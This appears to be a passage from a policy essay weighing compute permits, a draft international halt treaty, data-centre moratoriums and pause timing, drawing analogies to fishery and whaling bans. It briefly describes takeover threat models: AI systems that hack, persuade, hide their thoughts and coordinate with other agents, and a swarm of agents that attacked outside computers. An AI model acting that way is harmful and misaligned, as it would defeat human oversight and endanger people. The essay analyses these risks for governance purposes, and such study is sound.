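The initial division is where mackerel countries get stuck, and there are three common ways to make it. The regulator can auction the permits. It can give them out in proportion to past use, which is called grandfathering:

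permits = γ × past use

where γ is a number below 1 that shrinks over time. Or it can multiply each company's current output by a benchmark, such as the computing power that an efficient company needs to produce one answer.

Grandfathering rewards the companies that raced hardest. If they expect it, they also have a reason to use as much computing power as possible before the rule starts, just as a country can catch more mackerel to strengthen its claim to a share. The regulator can prevent this rush by choosing a base year that is already over. Benchmarking rewards efficiency, but a company that produces ten times as many answers receives ten times as many permits, so benchmarking doesn't cap the total. That may be acceptable if the aim is cleaner production, but not if the aim is to stay below a threshold. Auctions avoid both problems but favour the companies with the most money.

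Trading is a bigger worry for safety. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, so it doesn't matter who holds the permit. But computing power spread over a hundred hospitals is far less dangerous than the same amount used by one company for research on its next model, and that company would probably outbid the hospitals. The krill fishery had a similar problem with concentration when boats crowded into a few spots while the total catch stayed within its cap. A regulator could limit how many permits one company may hold and issue separate permits for frontier research, which companies could not get in exchange for ordinary ones.

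The number of permits would also have to fall quickly. If better methods triple what a unit of computing power can achieve each year, and the regulator withdraws 10% of the permits, companies can still achieve 2.7 times as much as the year before. To hold capability steady, the regulator would have to withdraw two-thirds of the remaining permits every year. Rewarding efficiency, as Bornstein and Bedi intend, would make methods improve even faster.

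Grandfathering shares between countries would lock in the American lead, which China would be unlikely to accept, while equal shares would require the United States to give up that lead. The Montreal Protocol overcame a similar dispute by offering poorer countries extra time and money. An AI agreement could offer countries that accept a smaller share guaranteed access to the models that others build, provided they can use them on servers abroad without receiving the weights.

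## Deciding whether to stop altogether

Countries that can't agree on how to divide a cap could end the argument by setting every share to zero. Many researchers and some politicians now want governments to do roughly that with AI. Unlike a moving cap, such a stop applies to everyone until somebody lifts it.

### The case for stopping now

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. The figure reflects several basic disputes about AI safety that are still open, and he doesn't claim that it is precise. He writes that "we can't expect these disagreements to be resolved until it's too late", and he therefore wants a pause now.

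Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) lists the four skills that Irving thinks an AI system would need to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other agents. Companies deliberately train for skills very close to these. A company that finds them in its newest model has built roughly what it intended, but it still doesn't know what the model would do with them. A takeover would be about equally bad whether a hostile superintelligence resembled a cheat chasing a high score or an actor stuck in an evil role. When an interviewer from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, asked Irving which it would resemble, he said he didn't know.

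This argument has a gap, because research that can't settle these doubts before the danger arrives might not settle them during a pause either. But Irving needs only the weaker claim that answers are coming too slowly at the current pace. That is plausible, since companies replace their models within months and leave researchers little time to study each one.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that safe development depends on progress in safety, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capabilities back. Stopping altogether relies almost entirely on the third, so it makes most sense if the first two are weak. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) tells governments not to wait for another warning shot.

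### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe what a worldwide halt would involve in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, well below Irving's 50%, is unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in nuclear power.

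The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster poses little threat.

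Scher and colleagues chose a low limit of 10²⁴ operations because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. Some models already in public use exceed it, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But according to the trend Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. R1 came out in January 2025, so by spring 2026 a training run within the limit could have matched it. The limit is therefore less strict than it looks, and it would allow increasingly capable models if research continued.

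The treaty would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to such research. Governments would check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. If a country defied the halt, members could impose sanctions and eventually act to disrupt its project.

Scher and colleagues admit that the halt could last decades, that the world would go without useful abilities, and that the United States would give up its lead. They also concede that the political will doesn't exist yet and suggest building up to the treaty in stages.

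### Stops aimed at data centres

Other campaigns aim to stop companies from building data centres. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centres until Congress passes certain laws. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses and share AI's profits with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and local communities could reject them.

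The bill has more than one purpose. It quotes warnings about human extinction, yet companies could keep training stronger models on the chips they already have, because methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues propose almost the reverse, letting data centres run existing models but banning the training of stronger ones.

Neither version of the bill has got far. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) shows the Senate version in the committee that received it in March, and LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) shows that the House version was sent to committee in June. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill at the outset as unlikely to advance. Both versions will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

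The Limits to AI Act, proposed by the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, is more clearly about resources. Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026) presents it as a response to AI's current energy and water use, air pollution and noise, as well as the risk of losing control. Some critics of the industry think a focus on resources is too narrow. ZNetwork's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* accepts that communities may want moratoriums, but argues that the technology industry's wider economic role matters more than its data centres' footprint.

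These resource arguments may well justify limits on data centres, but they can't show that AI research needs to halt. An efficient data centre that nobody objects to could still train a dangerous model.

### The Arctic fishery that nobody opened

Governments have sometimes banned commercial fishing in an area before it began. As summer ice retreated from the central Arctic Ocean, boats became able to reach some of its 2.8 million square kilometres of international waters for the first time. Nobody knew what fish lived there. In 2018 nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, and the European Union agreed not to allow commercial fishing there until they had enough science to manage it. The agreement came into force in June 2021 for 16 years, after which it renews automatically every five years unless a member objects.

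Members of the agreement share a research programme and may allow small exploratory fisheries under agreed rules. *Unexpected fish and squid in the central Arctic deep scattering layer* (Snoeijs-Leijonmalm, Flores and colleagues, 2022) reports that a survey from a ship drifting with the ice found only sparse fish. The agreement has kept commercial boats out at almost no cost, since no crew lost work and no company had to scrap a boat. If there are few fish to catch, members may also have given up very little.

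Governments can wait too long to stop fishing. In one stretch of international water in the Bering Sea, boats caught nearly 1.5 million tonnes of pollock in 1989 and only about 10,000 tonnes in 1992. Governments then agreed to stop fishing there, and the fishery has never reopened.

The Arctic agreement was easy partly because nobody's income depended on fishing there. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban on something no company yet does, such as letting AI run an entire research programme without people. Such a ban gets harder each year as companies hand more of the work to AI.

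### The whaling ban that outlived its replacement

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted by 25 to seven, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons. It promised to assess the effects and consider new limits by 1990. The ban is still in force, although in 1994 the commission adopted its carefully tested formula for setting catch limits.

Members of the International Whaling Commission would not use its formula for setting catch limits until they had agreed on inspectors and observers, and those talks failed in 2006. By then many governments objected to killing whales at all, so proof that a small catch was safe no longer satisfied them. Lifting the ban on commercial whaling takes a three-quarters majority. Norway, which had objected to the ban from the start, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to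 resume it too. Both countries say they base their quotas on the commission's formula.

The whaling ban cut the number of whales killed from more than 10,000 a year around 1980 to fewer than 1,000 in 1990. But people often credit it with recoveries that began earlier. For example, the International Whaling Commission had already protected humpback and blue whales in the 1960s.

A zero limit is also easier to police than a quota. The Soviet Union killed about 180,000 whales that it did not report, mostly while quotas or partial bans were in force. Under a full ban, inspectors who see a ship whaling have less to check, although Japan's permits for scientific whaling left a large loophole.

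The halt hurt whaling towns, including some that hunted minke whales from stocks in no immediate danger. The commission also lost its influence over Japan's catches.

### Lives lost to delay

Apart from the worry that rivals won't stop, the most serious objection to halting AI is that people will die waiting for its benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering risky surgery.

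In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it gives people more expected years when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

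The choice is rarely between now and never, however. If the risk at launch starts at p and falls as safety research advances, the wait that gives people the most expected years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the model favours launching at once. The table uses Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400.

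| Risk if launched today | Best wait if risk falls 1% a year | If it falls 10% a year | If it falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 4.7 years |

Delaying an AI launch is pointless if safety research barely helps, and a short delay is enough if it helps a lot. If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50%, which is Irving's estimate, and falls by 10% a year, the best delay under Bostrom's formula is more than nine years. The risk at launch would still be 19%.

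The model also exaggerates the cost of a short wait. A death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. With that figure in the formula, a 10% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting nearly five years, where the table says none. (The lower rate would be wrong for a wait of several decades, because people alive today would grow old in the meantime.)

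In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, and says the models don't by themselves support any policy. His 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, argued that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. In the online discussion of the newer paper, a critic still expected people to quote its calculations as an argument for speed. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

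A halt could also preserve some of AI's benefits. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, argues that specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, can save lives without general superintelligence. Testing may also limit medical progress more than discovery does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. If regulators needed ten years to speed up trials and the discoveries would otherwise arrive in five, a two-year pause would do patients little harm.

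Bostrom would rather move quickly until the technology exists, then pause for months or a few years while researchers test the real system. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. The choice between these positions depends on whether a company can safely contain such a system while studying it, which can't be assumed after the swarm of AI agents that attacked outside computers.

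The lives lost to delay are a strong argument against a permanent ban, and against a pause of decades unless the risk is very high. They are a weak argument against a pause of a few years that makes AI much safer, and a weaker one against a moving cap that still lets patients use today's models.

### Risks on every side

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Approving a drug slowly protects patients from side effects, but others die because they can't get it. A ban on AI could likewise lead to a war over enforcement, or leave people without AI's help in a pandemic.

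Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) avoids the paralysis by limiting when the principle applies. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they can't put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures. The threat must also be realistic. AI fits the first two conditions fairly well, but people disagree about the third. A dying patient may care far more than a healthy 30-year-old about having superintelligence next year instead of in five years.

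Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) adds a consistency test, which a precaution fails if the same principle would forbid it. If a plausible route to catastrophe is enough to condemn the AI race, it also counts against a permanent ban that nuclear powers might enforce by attacking each other's data centres. Scher and colleagues address a related objection, that their treaty would invite authoritarian rule. They reply that the race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair and makes the ban the lesser risk, but it does not show that the ban is safe.

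Steel would then choose the least burdensome precaution that passes the test. Sunstein's objection therefore has some force against a permanent ban, but less against a pause that the main powers agree to and can verify. It doesn't defeat a moving cap, because few people think a waiting period or an audit could cause a catastrophe comparable to the one it is meant to prevent.

### A jump when the stop ends

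Bostrom warns that during a pause on building models, companies could accumulate better chips and methods, then use them all at once when the pause ended. Suppose a three-year pause covers only training, and each year methods improve threefold and the stock of chips doubles. The first models after the pause could be trained with 27 × 8, or 216, times as much effective computing power. Anthropic's six-week training delay had the same weakness on a small scale.

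Scher and colleagues try to prevent such a jump by restricting research. The restrictions are necessary because, with a threefold yearly improvement, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in just over four years, too few to be monitored under the treaty. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

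wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite. In this account investment drives AI, a pause would scare investors away, and development might never regain its momentum. A pause can hardly cause both a sudden leap and a lasting slump in the same companies. A narrow pause on training makes the leap more likely, and a broad one that investors expect to last makes the slump more likely.

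The danger of a leap is a good reason to end a pause gradually. If a regulator let effective computing power triple at most every six months, the 216-fold increase would take about two and a half years, leaving time to stop if something went wrong. The objection applies mainly to a temporary pause that leaves research alone, and to some extent to a permanent ban, which would have to suppress research forever. It applies less to a moving cap, which already spreads out the increase.

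### Resilience instead of limits

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, not to an alien species. If they are right, people will adopt AI gradually, and there may be no single level of capability at which it becomes catastrophic. Drastic measures against superintelligence could then do more harm than good.

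Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human organisations will set the pace of change. They take automated AI research seriously, although in their tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They call resilience the most neglected defence. It includes repairing software before attackers find its flaws and keeping staff who can run a hospital when its AI fails.

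Those rejections are real evidence, but AI can speed up research without writing a good paper, as METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests. Most ecological experiments don't show sharp thresholds, but that is also limited reassurance, because random variation can hide a threshold.

Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, favour the attacker, and that even defences that eventually succeed can arrive too late. If new models brought a new kind of hacking attack every four months and defenders needed six months to deal with each one, they would never catch up. If a cap stretched the interval to nine months, they would be up to date for three months in every nine. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", so resilience and limits can work together.

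The argument for resilience is a strong objection to a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits of AI even after defences had improved. It also weakens the case for a pause if the main danger is misuse or dependence on AI, but not if the main danger is losing control of AI, because nobody can adapt after extinction. The argument fits well with a cap that rises as defences improve.

### Who gains from a freeze

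Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry bends rules to its own advantage. The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei runs one of the companies that a limit might protect from new rivals.

European privacy law offers some evidence that rules can concentrate a market by accident. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect in 2018, and that concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. Fixed costs are one reason to expect AI rules to have the same effect. A yearly audit that costs $20 million takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $20 billion in sales, but 20% at one with $100 million.

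Regulators can exempt small companies from audits, but it is harder to keep a halt from protecting established companies against competition. Under the draft treaty, established companies could keep selling models trained with far more than 10²⁴ operations, while newcomers could never legally train one that large. The leaders would lose their future products, but nobody could overtake them by training a larger model. Governments could make them license their existing models to rivals at a regulated price, though someone would have to set that price.

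The danger may be real despite this objection. Phasing out CFCs was right even though DuPont could profit from the substitutes. The objection applies to all three kinds of limit, and most strongly to a permanent ban, which would keep the companies in their current order forever. The objection is a reason to give outsiders control over the details of the rules.

### Harmless uses

A broad moratorium blocks activities that its supporters don't want to stop. The Senate bill counts any site above 20 megawatts as an AI data centre if it has liquid cooling or racks that use a very large amount of power, whatever it computes. That could include a large supercomputer used for weather forecasting, in which case its owner couldn't upgrade it during the moratorium.

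Training limits have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to its developers, the largest version of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just above the limit in the draft treaty. Somebody might use a protein model to design a toxin, but it is a long way from superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars, and most small training runs would need no approval. The whaling ban has always had a similar exception, which lets Indigenous communities in places such as Alaska and Greenland hunt whales for their own needs within limits the commission sets. The AI exception would be harder to apply, because deciding whether a model is specialised enough takes expert judgement, whereas whales are easy to count. It would also give companies a reason to describe general models as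 narrow ones.

This is a strong objection to a permanent ban with few exceptions and to a data-centre freeze meant to prevent superintelligence. It matters less for a short pause, since most harmless work can wait a few months. A moving cap has the same problem if it rations all computing power alike, but a regulator can correct the boundary at each review.

### Stops that never end or never begin

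Bostrom fears that a pause presented as temporary could become permanent. A tightly enforced worldwide ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, and each year's decision-makers might find it safer to wait one more year. A company that pauses alone while ahead has a natural deadline, because it will want to resume when a rival catches up. Some past stops lasted too long, others ended roughly as planned, and one proposed stop never began.

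| Stop | Intended end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Some experiments splicing genes from different organisms, 1974 | A scientific conference | Most resumed under safety rules after the conference in February 1975 |
| Commercial whaling, from 1985–86 | New limits considered by 1990 | Still in force, though some countries whale outside it |
| Northern cod, 1992 | Two years | Lasted until 2024 |
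| US funding for some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | A new review policy | Ended in December 2017 |
| Training of AI models stronger than GPT-4, requested in 2023 | Six months | Never began |

The pauses in gene-splicing and virus research could end once experts and officials had written safety rules, which was a fairly narrow condition. The cod closure lasted because the fish didn't come back, which is a good reason for a long stop. The whaling ban lasted partly because its supporters' aims changed from managing whales to protecting them.

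A halt on AI could easily prove as hard to lift as the whaling ban. The conditions Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include a years-long record of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. They add that leaders may want solutions to unemployment and the concentration of power. Every extra condition gives somebody a reason to keep the ban, even if alignment is solved. The Senate bill has the same problem, because its moratorium would continue until Congress agreed on jobs, electricity bills and AI safety together.

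A fixed end date avoids this but risks the limits ending suddenly, as happened to the krill fishery's area ceilings. A six-month AI pause that simply expired would let every company race ahead at once.

The objection is therefore strongest against temporary pauses that have no workable ending. It also applies to a permanent ban, which lasts only as long as powerful countries support it. It is weaker against a moving cap, which can be set between zero and unlimited. Governments that want a pause could put the cap into law before the pause begins. If they failed to agree on an extension, the pause would then be followed by a waiting period and a limit on research computing that were already law.
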